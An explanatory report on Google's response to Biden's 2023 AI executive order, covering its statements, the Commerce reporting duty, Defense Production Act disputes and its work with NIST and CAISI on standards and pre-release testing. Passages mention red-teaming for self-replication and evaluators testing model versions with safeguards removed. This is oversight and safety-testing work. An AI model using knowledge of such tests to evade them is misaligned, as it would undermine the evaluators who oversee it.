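# Google's response to Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on artificial intelligence

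## What the order asked of AI developers and what Google said when it was signed

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to the US government on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It covered safety testing, civil rights, privacy, competition, immigration and the government's own use of AI, and it required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

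Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had a stake in the order because it trains some of the world's largest AI models, rents computing power to other developers through Google Cloud, and sells software to federal agencies. Its public reaction on the day the order was signed was a few sentences from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, which committed the company to very little.

### The order's legal force and the parts that touched Google

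An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities and deadlines for departments and direct officials to use powers that Congress has already granted. It cannot create new powers over private companies or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2023), states some of these limits. Agencies had to carry it out within existing law and available funds, and it gave nobody a right to sue the government. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so the order could encourage them to act but not require them to.

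Most of the order therefore bound officials. Biden needed authority from a statute to impose duties on companies. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. He based the rules on cloud computing on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Axios noted on the day of the signing that anything more durable would have to come from Congress.

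The reporting duty most directly affected Google as a model developer. It covered "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. Companies building such models above a set amount of training compute had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and results from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance on testing and managing these models.

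A different provision covered Google Cloud. It directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for American companies that rent out computing power and storage. The regulations would require a provider to report whenever a foreign person used its machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the provider the same information and verify the identity of their foreign account holders. Google would have no obligations under this provision until the department turned the proposals into rules.

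Some of the order's provisions were good news for Google as a government supplier. The order discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI. It also told the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to draw up a scheme for prioritising generative AI products in the security authorisation process for cloud services, and to make commercial AI easier for agencies to buy. Suppliers could also expect more scrutiny, since the White House budget office was to advise agencies on testing vendors' claims independently and on applying minimum risk practices to the AI they bought.

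The order's guiding principles included "addressing risks from dominant firms' use of key assets" to disadvantage competitors. Biden gave semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data as examples of these assets. He named no company, but Google has large amounts of all four.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Google had already promised to do some of what the order covered. In July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in a set of voluntary commitments at the White House, where, as Yao (2023) showed in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*, Walker represented the company. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would:

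- red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns
- share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images
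- publish reports on each major model's capabilities and limits
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a few others as the benchmark. VentureBeat pointed out in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that nobody could enforce the commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

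Google welcomed them in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, saying it was "proud to join" the other companies and calling the day a milestone for the industry.

In its July commitments, Google agreed to test for biological risks, cyber capabilities and self-replication, and to publish the results it could responsibly disclose. Biden's October order required developers to give the government their red-teaming results on nearly the same subjects. The commitments called for a public report when a model was released, while the order required reporting once a company was training a model or planning to. The order also required reports on computing clusters and foreign cloud customers, which the July commitments did not mention.

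### Google's position before the order

Several months before Biden signed the order, Google had told the administration what kind of regulation it wanted. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023) had invited comments, due by 7 July 2023, on a planned National AI Strategy, and received 491, including Google's. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, most of Google's filing was about the federal AI workforce. Google also asked Congress to authorise and fund a national research resource for AI, and proposed a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council to look for gaps in research and development.

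MeriTalk reported that Google and IBM both supported flexible, risk-based rules, which grow stricter with the likely harm of a given use. Both companies wanted the government to fully implement NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms of AI systems, and both strongly opposed a single new "super regulator". MeriTalk also quotes at length IBM's argument that government should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone.

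Google had addressed this point a month earlier in a filing to the Commerce Department, which Competition Policy International quoted in *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI*. Google supported "a hub-and-spoke approach", with a central agency like NIST "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation", and rejected a "Department of AI". Under this approach, a banking regulator would deal with AI in lending and a health regulator with AI in medicine, while NIST supplied both with technical knowledge. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the filing, Google also accepted that audits and certifications could give assurance about AI systems but warned that they were hard to put into practice.

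Google did not oppose regulation as such. In its policy paper *Responsible Progress in AI*, it called for a framework that "ensures accountability and enables trust". Walker was also less firmly against a new regulator when speaking than the company was in writing. He told a newspaper in June 2023 that he was "not opposed" to a new body to license large language models, though he added that NIST was already well placed to lead, as Newsio reported in *Google Challenges OpenAI's Calls for Government A.I. Czar* (2023). OpenAI was then asking for much more, an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment. Google has since moved some way towards a dedicated body, suggesting in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* an industry-funded regulatory organisation for frontier AI under federal oversight.

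The order gave Google much of what it had asked for in its 2023 filings. Biden created no AI regulator, spread the work across existing departments and gave NIST the main role in technical guidance. He also set up a White House AI Council, but its job was to coordinate agencies, not to survey research gaps as Google had proposed. Compulsory reporting is the clear exception, since neither MeriTalk nor Competition Policy International describes Google as asking for anything like it.

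### Walker's statement of 30 October 2023

Walker posted his reaction on the day of the signing, and the White House (2023) reproduced it. He wrote that AI should benefit everyone in America, and that Google was reviewing the order and was "confident that our long-standing AI responsibility practices will align with its principles". He ended with a line about continuing to work together for good. A version in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order* ends differently, with Walker looking forward to "engaging constructively with government agencies", including by "making government services better, faster, and more secure".

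Walker gave no verdict on the order. He probably meant "reviewing" literally. The order ran to 111 pages, according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*, and Walker, who was also chief legal officer, had good reason not to judge such a document within hours.

The word "principles" narrows the statement further. Section 2 of the order lists eight "guiding principles and priorities", among them that AI should be safe and secure and that the government should protect consumers and privacy. The duties on developers are in section 4. Walker may not have had that division in mind, but his sentence fits it, since a company can share the aims of section 2 and still object to a reporting duty, its legal basis or the threshold that triggers it. He mentioned none of these. He claimed that Google's existing practices would turn out to fit, and he promised no changes to them.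 The only subject in the order that he singled out was government services, an area where Google had products to sell.

The White House nevertheless included his post in a list, published the next day, of companies, members of Congress and civil society leaders who had "applauded" the order. A place on that list is weak evidence of support. For example, the White House quoted Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce only on the priorities he appreciated, but his full statement, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), was more mixed. Fox Business quoted his view that "more work needs to be done", and FedScoop quoted his complaint that "substantive and process problems still exist", including deadlines too short for proper consultation.

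### Microsoft, NetChoice and the trade associations

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the order itself, which Walker did not do. Smith called it "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology" and said it built on the July commitments, but he was no more specific than Walker about the reporting duty. Amazon's response was closer in tone to Google's. Its spokesperson told Fox Business that the company supported responsible AI development and would help its customers as they worked to implement the order.

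The sharpest criticism came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He argued that existing rules already covered AI and that the order left any investment in it "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". That last claim goes beyond the order's text, because the reporting section let the Commerce Department collect information about models but gave it no power to license or stop them. His complaint about presidential power was better founded, because Biden was using a national defence law to demand information from commercial developers. NetChoice repeated the criticism in *Biden's AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight*, published before a House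 subcommittee hearing on the order.

Szabo's statement is not reliable evidence of Google's own opinion, because Google belonged to other associations that said different things about the order. The Software & Information Industry Association, which also represents Google, gave it "top-level support" but objected that some requirements on companies were poorly matched to the risks and that the FTC should not focus on competition in AI. Axios reported that Google was also part of industry groups that welcomed the order, but did not name them. The same report quoted praise from TechNet, a technology trade group, whose president, Linda Moore, said the order would strengthen American leadership in AI. An association's members have different interests and may not all share every complaint it makes. For example, Google was already a market leader, so it seems unlikely to have shared Szabo's concern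 that the order would keep new competitors out.

It is reasonable to suspect that this arrangement suits Google, because the company can be courteous in its own name while NetChoice opposes the order. Axios noted the overlapping memberships and the industry's long record of lobbying against regulation, and expected the companies' real positions to show as agencies carried out the order. Confirming the suspicion would require some evidence that Google had shaped or approved NetChoice's position on the order, and neither Axios nor FedScoop reported any.

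### Walker's remarks in April 2024

Walker was more favourable at a public panel on 10 April 2024, which The Hill's *Advancing America's Leadership in AI* lists as sponsored by a TechNet initiative. He said that efforts to align the governance of AI around the world were going "surprisingly well". The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI 'going surprisingly well'* reports that he saw "a lot of positive alignment" in Europe's new rules, Biden's order and NIST's risk framework. He was praising governments for converging on similar ideas, with the order as one example.

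Walker's position on how to regulate AI had not changed since the 2023 filings. He said the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency" more than it needed an AI agency, a phrase IBM had used in its own filing the previous July. He asked for an "enabling" framework that struck a balance on copyright and avoided a patchwork of state laws. Biden's 90-day deadline for the reporting duty had passed about ten weeks earlier, and The Hill quoted nothing from Walker about it.

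## The duty to report large AI models and what is known of Google's compliance

The reporting duty, which Walker did not mention in his April 2024 remarks, applied to very few companies, and Google was an obvious candidate. A week after the order was signed, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that would have to disclose details of future large models. It is much harder to establish whether Google did so.

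### Who had to report, and what

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty on companies, rather than imposing it directly. Section 4.2(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave her 90 days, until 28 January 2024.

A company came under the duty if it was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. It then had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about:

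- its current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to make it safer

Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This wording left a gap, because a developer that had not tested for one of these dangers had no results to report on it.

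Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Google could fall under both parts of the duty because it trains its own models in its own data centres.

### The thresholds, and where Gemini stood

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model depended partly on what the model could do, which is hard to judge before anyone has trained it, so he set interim thresholds based on computing power and left the Commerce Department to revise them. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that collected the reports, proposed changes.

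| What triggers a report | Interim threshold, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Unchanged |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, networking above 100 Gbit/s, all in one data centre | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, networking above 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |

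The model threshold is a total number of operations, while the cluster threshold is a speed. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum speed through a whole training run, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as fast would fall below the cluster threshold but could still produce a reportable model in about 116 days at full speed. At full speed, the faster cluster would reach the much lower biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

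Google has not published the training compute of its Gemini models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates that Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold. BIS made a broader statement that covers the models that followed in 2024. Citing Epoch's survey of large models from that April, it wrote in its proposal that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

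These estimates come from outsiders, and "virtually all" allows for exceptions, but they suggest that the Gemini models on the market when BIS wrote were too small to trigger the reporting duty. If so, anything Google had to report would have concerned its computing clusters and larger models it was training or planning.

### From the January 2024 survey to the proposed rule

In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

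On 29 January 2024, the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, which listed the compulsory reports as a completed task but named no company. It also noted that the Commerce Department had proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers, which concerned Google Cloud. Six months later, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* found that the department had still published no details of the reporting requirements.

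Biden had asked for continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would send back detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters.

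The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the January survey as a "pilot" in its press release on the proposal. No further survey seems to have followed. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump revoked the order a little over three months later.

### The evidence on Google

Google made its most specific promise before BIS had sent out its survey. Google DeepMind developed Gemini, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that outside experts would red-team Gemini Ultra and that Google would share the results with the US government, in line with Biden's order (Milmo, 2023, *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT*). The Guardian paraphrased him in this December 2023 report on Gemini's launch, so the link to the order may be the newspaper's wording.

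Hassabis was talking about a future step, since Google did not plan to release Ultra until early 2024. If Epoch's estimate is right, Ultra alone would not have triggered a report, so he was offering more than the thresholds required. Sharing the results would still have fitted Google's voluntary commitments of July 2023.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) is vaguer. The company described how it was making its reviews of AI projects, more than 500 that year, part of its general system for managing business risk. It wrote that this approach "will help us fulfill new directives", such as Biden's order, a set of international principles from the G7, and the European Union's AI Act. The passage describes internal preparation and does not mention the Commerce Department or any report to it.

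Despite the promise to share results, there is no official confirmation that Google filed them. BIS referred in its proposal to "companies that completed the survey" but did not name them. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Google answered the survey or whether its answers were complete.

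Google probably answered the survey. It was compulsory, Google fitted the description of its recipients, and Hassabis had already said publicly that the company would share test results. Refusing would have carried legal risk, and answering would have brought little bad publicity because the answers were secret. This is an inference from Google's incentives, though, and it does not show what the company reported.

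The number of companies involved is unclear. More than seven months after sending the survey, BIS still estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. It may have chosen a wide range to protect the respondents, or it may have been unsure of the number.

### The case for compulsory reports

The administration publicly justified the reporting duty on safety grounds. In an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public". He called this a bar that companies had to meet. However, section 4.2(a) only required companies to report and set no standard for their models to meet.

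BIS based its argument on the needs of military suppliers instead. It wrote that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need to build the largest models into their products to remain competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many American companies could produce such models and whether it should stimulate their development. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It needed warning of dangerous capabilities as well, because foreign adversaries and terrorists might use the same models.

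Much of this information was available only from the developers. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised to publish reports, but these would come too late for officials who wanted to know which models were in training or how well the weights were protected.

Some supporters thought BIS was asking for too little. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the rule "a promising first step" in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), a comment by its staff member Hamza Chaudhry. Chaudhry's main concern was that companies would control what the government saw. He argued that developers usually report average test results, which can hide the rare failure that matters most when the danger is a biological attack. He asked BIS to collect the raw data, including anomalous results, along with anonymised details of the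 testers' expertise and conflicts of interest.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week, and employees to be able to tell BIS confidentially if their employer's report was misleading. A registry of large collections of AI chips would let officials check developers' reports against the hardware they had. These proposals are sensible responses to a real weakness in BIS's plan, which relied on companies' own accounts even though the Defense Production Act also lets officials inspect records and premises. The drawback is that a government archive of raw results on biological weapons would be dangerous if it were stolen or leaked.

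### Objections to frequency, burden and security

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents business in general, commented on the same day as Chaudhry. Neither asked BIS to abandon the rule. They also didn't attribute their views to any particular member, so their comments are not evidence of what Google thought.

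The Chamber and CCIA both objected to quarterly reports. The Chamber wanted annual ones, while CCIA would have accepted one or two a year and asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. Each report was to cover a company's plans for the next six months, so two reports a year would cover the whole year. With only one, a company could plan, start and finish a month-long training run before its next report was due.

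BIS had estimated that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Both associations divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each and said the true figure would be higher. The Chamber, which had asked its members, said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, red-team them and forecast customers' demand for computing power.

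However, the Chamber was wrong to call 333 hours BIS's maximum estimate per company. BIS expected at most 15 companies, so 333 hours was the lowest average, and with five companies it would have been 1,000. Even several thousand hours would be a minor burden for a company of Google's size. The objection is stronger for a small developer that has raised enough money for one very large training run.

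The security concern is harder to answer. The reports would have shown where the largest clusters were, how companies protected their weights and what dangerous things their models could do. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", yet it proposed to receive the quarterly notifications by email. CCIA asked for a safer method of submission, limits on how much data BIS collected, and a public explanation of how BIS would protect it. Both associations also wanted a guarantee that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. BIS could have granted nearly all of this without weakening the reporting duty, and it had invited comments on how to collect and store the data.

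### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The legal objection went further because, if correct, it meant the Commerce Department could not demand the reports at all. Republicans in Congress pressed it throughout 2024. Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo in June that the Defense Production Act was meant for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". She replied that modern defence depended on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the reporting duty, published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) and added that the act exists to remedy shortages and that there was no shortage of AI.

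The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published a fuller version of this argument. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepted that the act gives the president broad power to collect information. But she argued that he may use that power only to enforce or administer the act itself, which is about securing goods and services for national defence. Past presidents had invoked the act for minerals, weapons components and vaccines. Mehra argued that Biden was using it against speculative harms such as bias, fraud and lost jobs. She added that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in unclear statutes.

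The argument is weaker than it first appears. Mehra took her examples of non-military aims from other parts of the order, whereas section 4.2(a) refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. BIS had also set out a detailed military case by the time she wrote. She acknowledged that she had no figures for the cost of compliance, and BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year across the entire industry would do little to support a claim of great economic significance, even if the true figure were several times higher. She also thought that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to part of what BIS was asking for.

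The Institute for Law & AI based its reply on section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and expressly covers studies of the industrial base. BIS had long used this power to survey industries and last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. The institute called two of the public objections "legally dubious": that the act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI presents no national emergency.

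It gave less support to making the duty permanent. Earlier surveys had been one-time exercises, and President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that using section 705 to collect such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. His remark does not bind a court, but an indefinite duty to report in peacetime departed from past practice. This seems to be the critics' best point, and it applies much more to the quarterly rule than to the single survey that BIS actually carried out.

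Nobody had sued by July 2024, when the institute was writing. The dispute resurfaced in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, wrote that Biden had used only the act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably invoking its much stronger power to compel companies to accept contracts. He thought Biden's precedent would still make it harder for an AI company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

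## Google's work with NIST on standards and model testing

NIST asked AI developers for help during the period when BIS was demanding reports from them. Google voluntarily sent NIST comments, joined a consortium that NIST ran and, in May 2026, agreed to let NIST test models before their release.

### What Biden told NIST to produce

NIST (2023) described its main assignments under the order in a notice of 21 December 2023, which also asked the public for advice. The agency had to:

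- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI
- create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems, especially abilities that people could use to cause harm
- write guidelines for red-teaming, above all for dual-use foundation models
- contribute to a Commerce Department report on labelling, detecting and tracing AI-generated content
- help the department draw up a plan, within 270 days, for promoting AI standards internationally

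None of these documents would bind a company. NIST cannot punish a developer that ignores its standards, whereas a developer that ignored the BIS survey risked a legal penalty. BIS also kept its reports secret, while NIST published the comments it received and refused confidential ones, so companies had good reason to leave sensitive information out of their comments to NIST.

NIST's red-teaming guidelines were voluntary, but under the order they would have shaped the test results that developers had to report to the Commerce Department. Axios (2024) expected that companies would have to follow NIST's generative AI frameworks closely, which gave them a reason to influence the drafting.

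### Google's comments on the risk framework in 2021 and 2022

Google had been advising NIST on AI since 2021, when the agency began planning its risk framework. Google's *Request for Information* (2021), named after the notice it answered, argued that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work, were the most effective way to deal with a number of AI problems, within the limits set by each sector's existing rules. Google supported NIST's plan to make the framework voluntary, arguing that flexible frameworks could keep up with the technology in a way that "static regulation cannot".

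Google also wanted NIST to consider the harm that could come from not using AI. It wrote that refusing to use an imperfect system might be irresponsible if the system did better than existing practice at a life-saving task. This is a sensible principle for a risk framework because people make mistakes too, though Google, which sells AI, also stands to benefit from it.

NIST had a draft of the framework by April 2022, and Google's *Request for Information* (2022) responded to it in much more detail. Google again praised the framework for being voluntary and flexible, then asked for changes, including some to its vocabulary. For example, Google wanted to replace "accuracy", which has a narrow technical meaning in AI, with "correctness" or "usefulness".

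Google also asked NIST to spell out the duties of developers and of the companies that run their systems. It pointed out that the developer of a general-purpose system often cannot see how it performs once another company is running it, and that the other company may modify it in ways that change the risk. A clearer division of duties would limit Google's responsibility as a supplier, but its point is correct, and a framework that overlooked it would have expected developers to monitor data they did not have.

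Google objected to a sentence in the draft suggesting that a system's existence could sometimes be the harm. It said harm comes from how people design, deploy and use a system, and gave the example of facial recognition, which can unlock a phone or track a criminal suspect. The distinction matters less for a system with a single purpose. One built to support mass surveillance, for example, would be harmful in almost any use, and Google had told NIST in 2021 that it would not design AI for that purpose.

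Google also asked NIST to acknowledge that desirable qualities can conflict. Simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks but often less accurate, so Google wanted each organisation to decide on the balance for its own products. On fairness, however, Google asked for more guidance, complaining that the draft gave organisations little practical help in assessing it.

In both years Google urged NIST to align its work with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2021 it had noted that certification to international standards could help a company show that it complied with regulations, as the European Union's draft AI Act envisaged. A company that sells in many countries saves a lot of work if one set of procedures satisfies several governments.

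### Google's 2024 submission and NIST's drafts

Google responded to the December 2023 notice on 2 February 2024, the last day for comments, according to NIST's list of submissions. Axios counted 202 comments. According to its one-sentence summary of Google's, the company said a risk framework for generative AI should provide a general roadmap that works with the global standards then in development. This was consistent with Google's requests in 2021 and 2022.

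Amazon and Meta also wanted NIST to build on existing standards. Anthropic more specifically urged NIST to concentrate its "limited resources" on a robust, standardised benchmark for generative AI. A common benchmark would let outsiders compare developers and would leave less to each developer's judgement than a general roadmap. In its 2022 comment, Google had also supported NIST's efforts to develop benchmarks.

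In spring 2024, NIST (2024) invited comments on four drafts. NIST wrote that responses to its December notice had informed three of them: the generative AI companion, the plan for global standards and an overview of ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content. The fourth, on secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, drew on a workshop held that January. NIST acknowledged its respondents only collectively, so their influence is hard to trace. Its report on synthetic content, which covers watermarking, detection and the prevention of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, also credits public feedback only in general terms.

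In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tests advanced models, published a draft on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) explained that the draft set out voluntary practices for stopping people from using a model to harm individuals, public safety or national security. NetChoice (2024) called the draft "unfortunately pessimistic" and said it did not adequately address the benefits of AI. It added that Biden had required the institute to write a paper, but not in that tone.

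That was NetChoice's view, and it is unclear whether Google commented in its own name on the misuse guidance or on any of NIST's other drafts that year. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had not finished the guidance when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), for further comment that same month.

There is better evidence that Google used NIST's original risk framework. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report*, published in February 2025, describes the company's methods for "governing, mapping, measuring, and managing AI risks", which are the framework's four functions, as aligned with the framework. This is Google's own account, and the alignment may have required little change, because Google had told NIST in 2022 that the four functions already matched its approach.

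### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 8 February 2024, six days after Google filed its comment. Google was among more than 200 members, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple (Insurance Journal, 2024). They were to work with NIST, academics, civil society groups, and state and local officials on safety standards. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said at the announcement that people needed to know how to measure AI's "capabilities, its limitations, its impacts" (NIST, 2024).

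Membership shows that Google was willing to take part, but little more. Nearly every large American AI developer joined, so Google would have drawn more attention by staying out. The list also does not show how many staff Google assigned to the work, what they contributed or whether NIST adopted any of it.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* described the change as a move away from safety evaluation and towards standards and coordination with industry, but the centre continued to test models. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised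 concerns about its independence.

### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

Testing an unreleased model requires much more cooperation from its developer than writing a standard does. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree to such testing, in deals the institute announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI announced an agreement with Google DeepMind on 5 May 2026, along with agreements with Microsoft and xAI.

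NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the arrangements. CAISI can evaluate a company's models before public release, assess them again afterwards and carry out related research. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model is capable of when it does not refuse dangerous requests. Staff from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use information they could not share with a company.

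NIST did not mention any power for CAISI to delay or block a release, and it described any resulting product improvements as voluntary. It also did not say how long before release Google would hand over a model. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not say whose models they were, so it is unclear how many, if any, involved Google's.

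NIST gave no reason for the gap between the 2024 agreements and Google's, and Google does not appear to have given one either. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) called the arrangement with the three companies a "renegotiated deal", which could suggest that Google had an earlier one. But Insurance Journal (2026) and MeriTalk reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Their account fits NIST's reference to "previously announced partnerships" better.

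Google may have given the government some information before 2026 even without an agreement. In December 2023, Demis Hassabis promised to share test results for Gemini Ultra. Results that a company chooses to share are weaker evidence than the government's own tests, since the company decides what to test and how.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the 2026 agreements a sharp departure from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. Officials had become more worried about the security risks of powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

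Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement. Reuters found on 11 May that the page no longer existed, and its address later redirected to CAISI's website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Next Web noted that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended, and that CAISI was still operating. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned early government access because foreign spies might target the models. Neither report links that concern to the deletion.

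### Useful standards or a forum without power

Google probably worked with NIST both because the industry needed shared standards and because NIST could not compel it to do anything. Its detailed 2022 comments would have improved parts of the framework whatever its motives, but it was also open about wanting the framework to stay voluntary.

In 2023, Google proposed a hub-and-spoke approach that left oversight to sector regulators and gave NIST an advisory role. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023) described NIST as a non-regulatory agency. The approach was weakest on general-purpose models. Checking whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack is not obviously any sector regulator's job, and if the task fell to NIST, a developer could decline to cooperate.

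Google has since proposed going further. The industry-funded body it suggested for frontier AI could verify that companies had security practices and incident response plans before they released a model. In July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hassabis called for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models independently. These proposals suggest that Google wants more than guidance, though the strength of that evidence depends on whether the body could stop a release.

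The government has continued to rely mainly on companies' consent. In August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google was also among six companies that agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Google's agreement to such measures is weak evidence of whether it would accept them as legal requirements.

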